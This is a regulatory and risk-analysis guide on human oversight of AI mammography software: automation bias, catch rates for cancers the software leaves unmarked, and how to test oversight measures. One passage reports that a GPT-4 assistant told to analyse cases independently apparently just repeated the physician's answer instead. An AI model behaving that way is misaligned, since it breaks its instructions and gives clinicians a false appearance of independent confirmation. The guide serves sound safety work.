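> The user is a radiologist who reads at least 3,000 screening mammograms a year and has completed the manufacturer's training. She reads each examination alone, with the software's outlines and the woman's previous mammograms on screen. She reads up to 30 examinations an hour, for no more than two hours without a break. She searches the whole image, including areas without an outline. She can dismiss any outline and recall any woman without anyone's approval. On average, users find at least 60% of the visible cancers that the software has not outlined and dismiss at least 90% of its false outlines.

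This version is longer and less commercially attractive. It rules out generalists, and the sales team can no longer promise faster reading without new evidence. Clinics have to provide the breaks and keep to the pace, so the manufacturer must state both in the instructions for use. The 60% is only a target until the risk analysis shows that patients would be safe enough if radiologists missed the other 40%.

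A study could now prove the manufacturer wrong. If radiologists working under these conditions found only 35% of the missed cancers, the manufacturer would have to change the design or stop relying on radiologists to catch missed cancers.

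## Analysing how oversight can fail

The manufacturer of the mammography software now claims that radiologists find at least 60% of the visible cancers the software leaves unmarked. A risk analysis has to show what could happen to the women whose cancers the radiologists also miss, and how many such women to expect. Manufacturers usually follow the risk management standard ISO 14971.

### From a wrong output to a harmed patient

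ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the identical American edition, states that the standard covers risks related to usability. The risk analysis should therefore include a clinician's failure to notice a device error, as well as hazards such as electric shock.

The standard connects causes to injuries in steps. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A sequence of events can turn it into a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard. That situation may then lead to harm, which means injury or damage to health. For the mammography software, the analysis might start with these two columns:

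| Step | Missed cancer | False outline |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The software puts no outline on a visible cancer | The software outlines harmless tissue |
| Sequence of events | The radiologist searches unmarked areas less carefully, overlooks the cancer and reports a normal result | The radiologist doubts her own judgement, accepts the outline and recalls the woman |
| Hazardous situation | A woman with untreated cancer waits for her next screening | A healthy woman has more imaging and perhaps a biopsy |
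| Harm | The cancer spreads, and she needs heavier treatment or dies | Anxiety, pain, or bleeding after the biopsy |
| Severity | Serious to fatal | Usually minor |
| Probability depends on | How many cancers the software misses and how many of those the radiologist misses too | How many false outlines there are and how many the radiologist accepts |

Automation bias appears here in the sequence of events rather than as the harm, because it injures nobody by itself. A radiologist who accepts every output without checking it will harm no patients on a day when every output is right. Automation bias also has no severity of its own, since it can lead to a needless scan or to a death, but it does have a frequency, which a study can measure and a better design can lower.

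Some manufacturers might prefer to enter automation bias as the hazard, and the definition of a hazard is probably broad enough to allow that. This causes few problems if the file still states the device error and the injury to the patient. But if a row reads only "automation bias, moderate, train the users", an assessor cannot tell what would go wrong or who would be harmed.

An annex to ISO 14971 divides the probability of harm into the probability that the hazardous situation arises and the probability that it then leads to harm. In the missed-cancer column, automation bias affects the first probability. The second depends on how fast the cancer grows and when the woman is next examined, which the manufacturer can estimate from the clinical literature.

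### Failures to analyse

Team-NB recommends that manufacturers include a flow chart of how people use the device. An analyst can go through the chart and ask what the radiologist might do wrong at each step. Automation bias will explain only some of these possible errors.

The most dangerous failure in the example is when the user overlooks a cancer that the software has also missed. Users may not expect the software to miss anything. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without software that marks aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst. Many of them trusted that the developers had tuned the software for high sensitivity, and they worried little about what it might miss.

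Radiologists can also miss things because they are concentrating on something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times larger than an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists did not see it. The viewpoint suggests that AI could help by marking what the reader overlooks. It can help with the findings it marks, but judging those marks can also narrow a radiologist's attention.

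Kim and colleagues designed their study mainly to test whether readers accept false alarms, and half of the scans contained at least one. Without the software, the three least experienced readers rated the places it wrongly marked as "certainly no aneurysm" in 19 of 30 cases. With the false marks on screen, they did so in 7 of 30, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three most experienced readers gave that rating 19 times both with and without the marks. These estimates are rough because each group had only three readers. The researchers had also first shown everyone five correct marks to build trust.

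Readers may also act on a false alarm that they don't believe. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Training readers to recognise the software's errors would do little to prevent this, because they already recognise them. The manufacturer should therefore analyse this as a separate sequence of events leading to the same harm.

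A radiologist can also ignore correct advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers dismissed 13 correct AI marks. The device's benefit depends on users acting on its correct outputs. Making radiologists more sceptical of false marks could also lead them to reject more of the correct ones.

Alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms because so many are false, makes this more likely. The risk is high in screening because cancer is rare. Suppose 600 of 100,000 women have a visible cancer and the software outlines 540 of those cancers. If it also outlines harmless tissue in 10% of the healthy women, an invented rate, 9,940 women will have false outlines, or about 18 for every cancer it correctly marks.

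Users may misread a score. Suppose the software also gives each examination a score from 1 to 10, and the top tenth of examinations get a 10. If that tenth contains 500 of the 600 cancers, a woman with a score of 10 has a 5% chance of cancer. A radiologist could easily take "10 out of 10" for near certainty. The radiologist might also take a 1 to mean no cancer.

Explanations can mislead in a similar way. ISO (2026) notes in its definition of explainability that an explanation shows why a result was reached, without showing that it was the best one. A coloured map may accurately show which part of the breast led the software to its result, even when the result is wrong. A radiologist who then treats the map as further evidence of cancer is counting the same error twice, because the map is not independent of the result.

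Time pressure makes several of these failures more frequent. In the study by Kim and colleagues, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with the software. Readers also found more aneurysms, so the faster pace did no obvious harm there. But if a clinic uses the saved time to see more patients, the radiologist may have too little time for a scan the software gets wrong.

Loss of skill could have a similar effect over several years. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a 2025 review, reports warnings that radiologists who rely on AI to interpret normal mammograms could lose diagnostic skill or become less familiar with normal images. The evidence is thin, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that the literature seldom raised the problem and had not systematically followed it over time. A manufacturer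 should still include it, because a catch rate measured before launch may not last. Lost skill would also matter when the software is down, and Team-NB and IG-NB ask in their questionnaire whether the manufacturer has assessed the risks of the system being unavailable.

### What guidance on machine learning adds

ISO 14971 applies to every kind of medical device and does not list the failures to expect from machine learning. A guide from the British standards body BSI and the American standards association AAMI, *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), helps to fill this gap. The guide, usually cited as BS/AAMI 34971, leaves the risk management process unchanged, but an annex gives examples of hazards, sequences of events, hazardous situations, harms and possible controls.

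The guide's most relevant topic for human oversight is overtrust, which means relying on a technology even when circumstances call for scepticism. Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* (2023), a software vendor's summary of the American edition, lists four circumstances in which overtrust can arise: users have too much confidence in the application, underestimate the risk, have a heavy workload, or lack confidence in their own ability. An overworked specialist and an unsure trainee may therefore accept the same false outline for different reasons, and a lighter workload would probably help the specialist more.

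BSI intended the guide to become the basis for international guidance, according to its *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023). ISO (2026) published that guidance in June as ISO/TS 24971-2, which builds on the earlier guide and covers applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. Its expanded table of hazards includes overtrust, and NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) describes the table as the most practically valuable part of the document. ISO/TS 24971-2 also has a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning.

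In the final draft of the specification, ISO calls human oversight critical for the safe use of devices that can operate with little or no direct user action. It recommends that the risk management team include people trained in usability engineering and people who know the clinical workflow. It also distinguishes the acceptance criteria for the device from the criteria for acceptable risk. The mammography software could meet an acceptance criterion of outlining 90% of visible cancers and still pose an unacceptable risk if radiologists overlook most of the remaining 10%.

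A manufacturer cannot get its catch rate from the specification. NSF observes that the specification identifies what to worry about but rarely how much to worry or how to measure it. It also excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, such as a product that drafts radiology reports with a large language model. Overtrust could be a greater problem for those devices. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes it as plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, though none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

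The notified bodies' questionnaire is less detailed but closer to what an assessor may ask. Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the manufacturer has listed the risks specific to AI and whether it has assessed the risks from use errors. In a note to the second question, they ask the manufacturer to consider that users may "not recognise or misunderstand the explanation of the outputs". The manufacturer should analyse these as two separate failures, because a radiologist may never notice that a coloured map is available, or she may see it and draw the wrong conclusion.

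They also ask whether the manufacturer has evaluated the gaps between ISO 14971 and ISO/IEC 23894, a general standard on AI risk. ISO/IEC 23894 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which would include commercial losses such as a lost sale. A company that has only a general AI risk register therefore still has to work out who could be injured, how badly and how often.

### Estimating how many cancers go undetected

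For errors of omission, a simple formula gives the number of harmful events to expect:

**expected harm events = cases × prevalence × device miss rate × (1 − catch rate)**

Prevalence is the share of cases with the disease, and the device miss rate is the share of those that the device fails to mark. The catch rate here covers only those misses, not false outlines. In the mammography example, 100,000 examinations at a prevalence of 0.6% include 600 women with a visible cancer. With a miss rate of 10%, the software leaves 60 of those cancers unmarked. What happens next depends on the radiologist:

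| Assumed catch rate | Cancers the radiologist finds | Cancers that go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 | 12 |
| 60% | 36 | 24 |
| 40% | 24 | 36 |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows, but three times as many cancers go undetected at a catch rate of 40% as at 80%. An assessor who sees only the software's accuracy cannot tell which row applies.

The formula counts each undetected cancer as one harmful event, which is reasonable if the harm is a delayed diagnosis. If the manufacturer defines the harm as death, it has to multiply the result by the probability that the delay is fatal.

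Better software does not necessarily reduce the number of undetected cancers. Halving the software's miss rate to 5% would leave 30 cancers unmarked. If radiologists still caught 60% of these, 12 would go undetected instead of 24. But radiologists may trust the improved version more and search less carefully. If they caught only 20%, 24 cancers would go undetected, as before. The manufacturer therefore shouldn't assume that radiologists' catch rate stays the same when it updates the software.

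If radiologists also dismiss 5% of the 540 correct outlines, another 27 cancers go undetected. The manufacturer claims that radiologists dismiss at least 90% of false outlines. If they dismiss exactly 90%, and each of the 9,940 healthy women in the earlier example has one false outline, 994 of them are recalled because of the software. These recalls are much less harmful than missed cancers but far more common.

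An average can also hide large differences between types of finding. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected the AI's false marks on 63% of benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits) but on only 21% of benign masses. A manufacturer with similar figures should calculate the risk for each type of finding separately, because an overall rate would overstate how often readers correct false marks on masses.

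### Why unaided performance gives the wrong catch rate

The catch rate from studies of radiologists reading without AI may not apply to radiologists using the software. The cancers that the software misses may be harder than average for people to see as well, and the software's outlines influence where a radiologist looks. Suppose radiologists find 80% of visible cancers unaided. A manufacturer that has no data on its users and applies this rate to the 60 unmarked cancers would expect only 12 to go undetected, which may be too low.

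*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strongly wrong advice can affect readers. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

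| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A manufacturer could not use these figures as catch rates in the formula. The radiologists were choosing a category for the whole mammogram, which is a different task from searching for an unmarked cancer. The system was simulated, and its error rate was high. The comparison is also between correct and wrong advice, so part of the difference may come from correct advice helping the radiologists. Still, it seems unlikely that very experienced radiologists would rate fewer than half of the mammograms correctly on their own.

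Warning users that an AI system is unreliable may not restore their performance to what it would be without the system. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. But information on the screen can make some difference. Second readers in the breast screening study corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or AI, and 13.6% when they did not.

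A catch rate therefore applies to a particular device, display and group of users. If the true rate for the mammography software is 40%, using the unaided figure of 80% in the risk file gives an estimate of 12 undetected cancers instead of 36.

### Probability scales and acceptance criteria

Many manufacturers convert their estimates into categories, such as "rare", "occasional" and "frequent". Team-NB lists several common faults in risk management, including the use of scales that do not reflect clinical reality. It gives the example of a scale on which "occasional" means once in every 10 to 100 cases, whereas Team-NB would typically describe something that happens to every tenth patient as frequent.

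Even a sensible scale can mislead if the manufacturer calculates the rate over the wrong group. Thirty-six undetected cancers in 100,000 examinations seem rare, at about one in 2,800, but they affect 6% of the 600 women who have a visible cancer and whom screening is supposed to help. A clinic that reads 25,000 mammograms a year could expect nine such cases in that time. The manufacturer should state both rates and explain which one it uses for the category.

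Team-NB also objects when manufacturers accept a risk solely because it has a low risk priority number or falls in the green area of a chart. A risk priority number is usually the product of scores for severity, probability and detectability. Suppose a missed cancer scores 5 for severity and 2 for probability, while a needless recall scores 2 for severity and 5 for probability. If their detectability scores are the same, their risk priority numbers are identical, even though the missed cancer may be fatal and the recall will probably cause a week of anxiety.

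A manufacturer may also give a missed cancer a favourable detectability score because "the radiologist reviews the image". The score is then based on an assumed catch rate that nobody has tested, and the low total makes the risk look acceptable.

According to Team-NB, the MDR requires manufacturers to decide on each risk individually, using criteria they have defined in advance. AAMI's edition of ISO 14971 also requires objective criteria but does not specify acceptable risk levels. The manufacturer therefore has to choose and justify a limit. It should do so before seeing the test results, or it may be tempted to choose a limit that the device has already met.

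A limit on total missed cancers would not be enough, because better overall sensitivity can hide a low catch rate. In the example, radiologists who find 80% of visible cancers unaided miss 120 of the 600. If they used the software, dismissed 27 correct outlines and found none of the 60 unmarked cancers, they would still miss only 87.

The manufacturer could instead set a separate limit for unmarked cancers, such as 24 undetected per 100,000 examinations. It might justify this limit by showing that radiologists reading without the software miss about as many of the same 60 cancers. If radiologists using the software caught 60% of them, it would just meet the limit. If they caught only 40%, 36 cancers would go undetected, and the software would exceed the limit by 12 regardless of the colour assigned on the chart.

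## Choosing oversight measures and showing that they work

If radiologists find only 40% of the cancers that the mammography software leaves unmarked, the manufacturer needs measures that help them find more. The MDR requires it to consider safe design first, then protection measures, then information and training.

The MDR does not say where a heat map or an override button belongs in that order. A sensible test is how far the measure depends on the user's attention. Software can hide its outlines until the radiologist has saved an opinion, whether or not she has read the manual. A heat map helps only if the radiologist looks at it, so it works as information even though it is part of the product, and an assessor could reasonably object if a manufacturer called it safe design.

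| Measure | Place in the order | Proof of implementation | Proof of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the clinician's view first | Safe design | Nobody can open the outlines before saving an opinion | Radiologists find more unmarked cancers and still recall those women after seeing the output |
| Withholding doubtful outputs, refusing unsuitable images | Safe design | The software refuses test images with known defects | Fewer wrong outputs reach users, who read the refused images with normal care |
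| Second alert on suspicious cases | Protection | The alert appears whenever a case meets the set conditions | Radiologists reverse wrong dismissals without many more needless recalls |
| Override and stop functions | Protection | The buttons work in every state of the software | Radiologists use them on wrong outputs, and in time |
| Confidence scores | Information | The score on screen matches the model's own figure | Radiologists catch more errors with the score than without it |
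| Explanations and heat maps | Information | The map shows the areas that influenced the output | Radiologists reject more wrong outputs but no more correct ones |
| Warnings | Information | The text is in the instructions or on the screen | Radiologists understand the warning and act on it |
| Training | Training | Course materials and attendance records exist | Trained radiologists catch more errors, including months later |

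### Implementation and effectiveness

Manufacturers need both kinds of proof. According to Team-NB, one common fault in risk files is that assessors cannot tell which records belong to which kind.

Suppose the manufacturer redesigns the mammography software so that the outlines stay hidden until the radiologist saves an opinion. A tester can verify implementation without a radiologist by trying every available way to see the outlines early, such as reopening the examination, using a second workstation or exporting the report. If every attempt fails, the manufacturer has shown that the function exists and works as specified.

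To prove effectiveness, the manufacturer has to show that radiologists now find more of the unmarked cancers. They might not, because a radiologist in a hurry can save "normal" after two seconds just to get to the outlines. The function would still pass every software test, even though the catch rate stayed at 40%.

### Recording the clinician's view first

The argument for hiding the output at first is that marks on a screen can change how people search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected findings. On cases where the tool had missed a finding, one radiologist's accuracy was 16.7% with the boxes and 66.7% without them. The other two did somewhat better with the boxes, and three readers are too few to estimate how often boxes reduce accuracy.

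It is much less certain that recording an opinion first solves the problem. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which designs that force people to think for themselves helped but made the system less pleasant to use. A recent experiment with medical users found no such benefit.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants (18 final-year medical students and 30 practising physicians) to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Half saw its advice before answering, and the other half answered first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. Over four blocks of ten sounds, the share of correct advice fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%,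 then zero.

Answering first did not improve performance overall. In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, participants who answered first gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The unaided answers of those who answered first did not become less accurate over the four blocks, but they became less confident in them. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves more readily than a system with such a good reported record. The last block also paired each sound with the wrong picture, so the result may not apply to ordinary errors.

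*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result with 70 American physicians and a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Physicians who first worked on a case alone scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after. Those who could use the AI from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%.

The two experiments differ mainly in the quality of the advice. GPT-4 alone scored close to 90%, so physicians usually gained by following it, whereas half the advice on heart sounds was wrong. The American trial is good evidence that physicians can benefit from accurate advice in either order. It provides little evidence on whether they would catch bad advice, because the researchers did not plant any.

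In the trial group where physicians answered first, the language model received the physician's answer together with the case. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering that answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. A physician using a device based on a language model could therefore mistake a repetition of her own opinion for independent confirmation. A manufacturer can avoid this by withholding her answer from the model until it has produced its own.

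Both experiments let participants change their answers freely, and this freedom may matter more than the order. In the GEMINI screening study, the AI could trigger another review but could not cancel a recall. The manufacturer of the mammography software could adopt a similar rule that a radiologist who decides on a recall before seeing the outlines needs a colleague's agreement to withdraw it. This would make her less likely to dismiss cancers she had found unaided, but it would also lead to some needless recalls and take up a colleague's time.

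A test therefore needs to measure the final decision as well as the first opinion. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees in breast imaging who had chosen the correct category for a case still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time. A test that recorded only the category would have counted those cases as successes.

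The software could also ask radiologists why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainees who changed a mammogram's category had noticed a finding they had overlooked, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Logging these reasons would help the manufacturer tell whether radiologists had looked at the image again or just deferred to the AI.

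Time pressure can weaken this measure too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and two weeks later with AI. Wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%. A time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. No group saw the AI's estimate before making their own, so the experiment cannot show whether estimating alone first protected against wrong advice. The larger errors are still a reason for manufacturers to test the measure at the pace of a real clinic.

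### Withholding doubtful outputs and refusing unsuitable images

A manufacturer can also design software to withhold an output that is probably wrong, which should keep users from following it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 259 American clinicians. Each treated nine simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these.

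The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, one group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of any prediction likely to do harm. The table gives the results for the conditions on which the AI was likely to mislead the clinicians.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
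| Conditions left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatments given for absent conditions | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra needless treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The result may also overstate the benefit, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, while a real device has to estimate when it is wrong.

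The mammography software would face the same difficulty with an image it cannot analyse, such as one blurred by movement. If it showed no outlines, the radiologist would see the same output as for a normal mammogram. Team-NB and IG-NB ask in their questionnaire how the system behaves when an input does not meet the requirements, and what the screen must then display. A clear answer would be a banner that states that the software has not analysed the image and stays visible until the radiologist has read the image unaided.

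The limit for refusing images also needs justification. If it is too strict, clinics may repeat X-rays that a radiologist could have read, and if it is too loose, the device will accept poor images.

### A second alert

In the example from the risk analysis, radiologists wrongly dismiss 27 of the software's 540 correct outlines. If a radiologist is about to report a mammogram as normal despite a highly suspicious outline, a second alert could prompt her to look again. The alert cannot help with the 60 cancers the software left unmarked, because nothing would trigger it. A manufacturer that offers a second alert as its control for missed cancers therefore has to distinguish cancers missed by radiologists from those missed by the software.

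The possible benefit is large. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of air leaks around the lung, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. The article also warns that junior doctors, who have the most to gain from a correct alert, may be harmed most by a wrong one. If a false alarm is repeated, the radiologist has to reject the same error twice, and she may accept it the second time. The example has 9,940 false outlines, so if every dismissal triggered an alert, she would soon be clicking away every alert.

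### Explanations and heat maps

An explanation should help the clinician see when an output is wrong. In an influential early test, a 2023 *JAMA* trial also led by Sarah Jabbour, 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

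*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each received 20 cases. One group had no AI support. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

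When both the model's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 80.0% of cases with the ranked list, 30.6% with the bare diagnosis and 30.4% with the reasoning. These figures only partly support the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. The reasoning was much safer than the list but no better than the bare diagnosis.

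GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases against 75%), which would help radiologists even if they checked nothing. Written reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format.

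*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy on 912 CT images rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they used heat maps. However, they had already read every image without the map, so the second look may have helped. The model missed or barely highlighted only about three to five tumours, so the study can show little about what radiologists do when a map is misleading.

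These studies differ most in how often the AI was wrong and whether the researchers analysed those cases separately. As with outlines, overall accuracy can rise substantially even when people catch only a small share of the AI's errors.

The effort of checking probably matters too. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an output less effort than accepting it blindly. A radiologist who reads in an explanation that a lump contains fat can check this on the image in seconds. She may learn little more from a coloured patch over the same lump than she did from the outline. Users may also not know what kind of explanation they are looking at. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants used the names of two different visual explanations interchangeably.

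Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. This is only partly reassuring for manufacturers, because the participants in the respiratory failure and heart sound experiments had medical training and still followed wrong advice.

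### Confidence scores

A confidence score should direct the clinician's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. This works only if the scores are accurate, so about nine in ten outlines with a score of 90% should contain a cancer. Even accurate scores don't direct the clinician to cancers that the device failed to outline, because those cancers have no score.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 94 radiographers and students on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants gave their own opinion, then saw a heat map, and later saw the AI's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, which is when a safety measure has to work. Because the diagnosis and percentage appeared together, the study cannot separate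 their effects. The data are also from 2021.

Broader reviews do not settle whether confidence signals help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies, and lists confidence signals among the factors that influenced this. But three of those 11 studies also reported over-reliance or a related bias. Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the manufacturer has determined that users need to see the quality of an output and, if so, how the device shows it. A manufacturer that relies on a confidence score to control a risk will need its own comparison of users with and without the score.

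### Override and stop functions

Small obstacles can discourage people from using an override. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If the mammography software lets a radiologist accept an outline with one click but requires a written reason for dismissing it, the design encourages errors of commission.

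A stop function depends on someone noticing that the whole system has become unreliable. In the heart sound experiment, the AI went from 90% correct to always wrong, but only 12.5% of participants reported a decline without prompting. Only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and manufacturers may be better placed than individual physicians to detect such failures, using tools that monitor many cases at once.

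### Warnings and training

Team-NB objects when manufacturers use a warning as a risk control without usability work to verify that people understand it and that it is effective. It also criticises risk files that name the instructions for use as the control without describing what information the manufacturer added to them.

A warning needs separate evidence that users understand it and that it works. Nearly every radiologist would understand "The software can miss cancers, so search the whole image," but a radiologist could repeat it correctly in a quiz and then search no more carefully than before.

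The experiment on withheld predictions shows how wide this gap can be. Clinicians in the withheld-prediction group had to confirm, before continuing, that a withheld prediction was not a negative opinion and that they should make their own assessment. They still left 42% of the conditions untreated, compared with 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues caution that some clinicians may not have fully understood the message even though they passed the check. Either way, the passed checks alone would have given a manufacturer good evidence that clinicians understood the warning, but would not have revealed that it did not work.

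Training may work better than an on-screen message because users can practise on the device's actual errors. When the AI withheld its prediction, the share of conditions left untreated rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision support tools before and by 13 points among those who had not. But the clinicians who had used such tools were also more often physicians and tended to be older, so their experience with the tools may not explain the difference.

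Team-NB expects manufacturers to identify any mandatory training or justify having none. Attendance records show only that the course took place. To count training as a risk control, the manufacturer should show that training increases the share of AI errors that users catch, and that the effect lasts until the next refresher course.

### When information is the only option

Manufacturers can fairly argue that some risks can only be controlled by giving users information. For example, a woman who has felt a lump in her breast needs further tests even if her mammogram looks normal, but the software cannot take her symptoms into account if the clinic's systems don't pass them on. The realistic control is an instruction telling staff to ask women about symptoms and send those who have them for a diagnostic examination. This instruction has a good chance of working because staff can find out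 about the lump and act on it, but the manufacturer still has to test whether they do.

The argument can also hold when a stronger measure would make matters worse. Section 2 of Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk ratio. If a manufacturer's own tests showed that recording an opinion first left the catch rate unchanged and delayed urgent reports, the manufacturer would have good grounds to reject that design. It would still have to consider the other design and protection measures before turning to a warning.

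The argument fails when the stronger measure is only more expensive or less popular with customers, and also when users cannot act on the information. Suppose the software more often misses a type of cancer that grows in thin strands and seldom forms a clear lump. The manufacturer must tell users about this, but a radiologist cannot know which mammograms contain such a cancer until she finds it, and the instructions already tell her to search every image. The manufacturer should therefore not lower its risk estimate because of the warning.

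## Testing whether users notice the device's errors

In their questionnaire, Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the manufacturer's usability validation covers "whether users blindly trust the product or check the results". The manufacturer of the mammography software can find this out only by giving radiologists wrong outputs and recording what they do.

The same part of the questionnaire has two easier questions, on whether users understand the instructions for use and whether they correctly recognise and understand the results. A radiologist could do well on both and still trust the software blindly. She may know that an outline marks a suspicious area and that the software can miss cancers, yet report an image as normal without searching the parts that have no outline.

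The notified bodies cite three clauses of the usability standard IEC 62366-1 for the question on understanding results, but only the standard as a whole for the one on blind trust. If the manufacturer objected that no clause requires a test for blind trust, the objection would be weak here, because its own risk analysis lists an overlooked cancer as a possible result of use error, and the standard requires it to consider such errors when it plans its final user test.

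### The process in IEC 62366-1

Team-NB lists what it expects in the usability engineering file of a manufacturer that claims to follow the standard. For the mammography software, the work would run roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer writes a use specification, which describes the users, their workplace and how they use the device. It can take most of this from the oversight claim, including the limit of 30 examinations an hour.
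2. It identifies features of the interface that affect safety, the use errors they could cause and the hazards that follow. The outlines, for example, may draw a radiologist's attention away from the rest of the image.
3. It describes hazard-related use scenarios, which are sequences of use that could end in harm, and selects those that the final test will cover. In one scenario, the radiologist dismisses a false outline, overlooks an unmarked cancer elsewhere and saves the examination as normal.
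4. It specifies the interface and plans how to evaluate it.
5. It builds the interface and improves it through formative evaluation, meaning user tests during development.
6. It runs a summative evaluation, the final user test, on the finished design.

The scenarios chosen in step 3 largely determine whether the final test will reveal anything about oversight. If the manufacturer selects only opening an examination, dismissing an outline and saving a report, every radiologist will probably pass. An assessor can identify missing scenarios by comparing those chosen with the risk file, since Team-NB expects the two to agree. Team-NB's list of common faults in AI software is less helpful because it covers unexplained outputs, poor data, excessive generalisation and untested fairness, but not usability.

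A manufacturer might try to leave the scenario out by calling it "abnormal use", arguing that the instructions tell radiologists to search the whole image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated its definition of abnormal use in 2026 to bring its vocabulary closer to the standard's. According to Research Collective, a human factors firm, use is abnormal only if the user knowingly and intentionally departs from normal use, and if the manufacturer could not reasonably do more to prevent this through the interface. A radiologist whose attention drifts to the outlines is not acting deliberately, and the manufacturer could still hide the outlines until she has recorded an opinion.

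Finding such problems costs less during formative evaluation, when radiologists can try a prototype and say what they are thinking as they go. If the prototype displays "0 findings" on images without outlines, and several radiologists say "nothing here" and move on within seconds, the manufacturer can remove the text before anyone depends on it. The manufacturer can also use these sessions to check that the cancers it plans to use in the final test are neither obvious nor impossible to see.

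### A summative test for the mammography software

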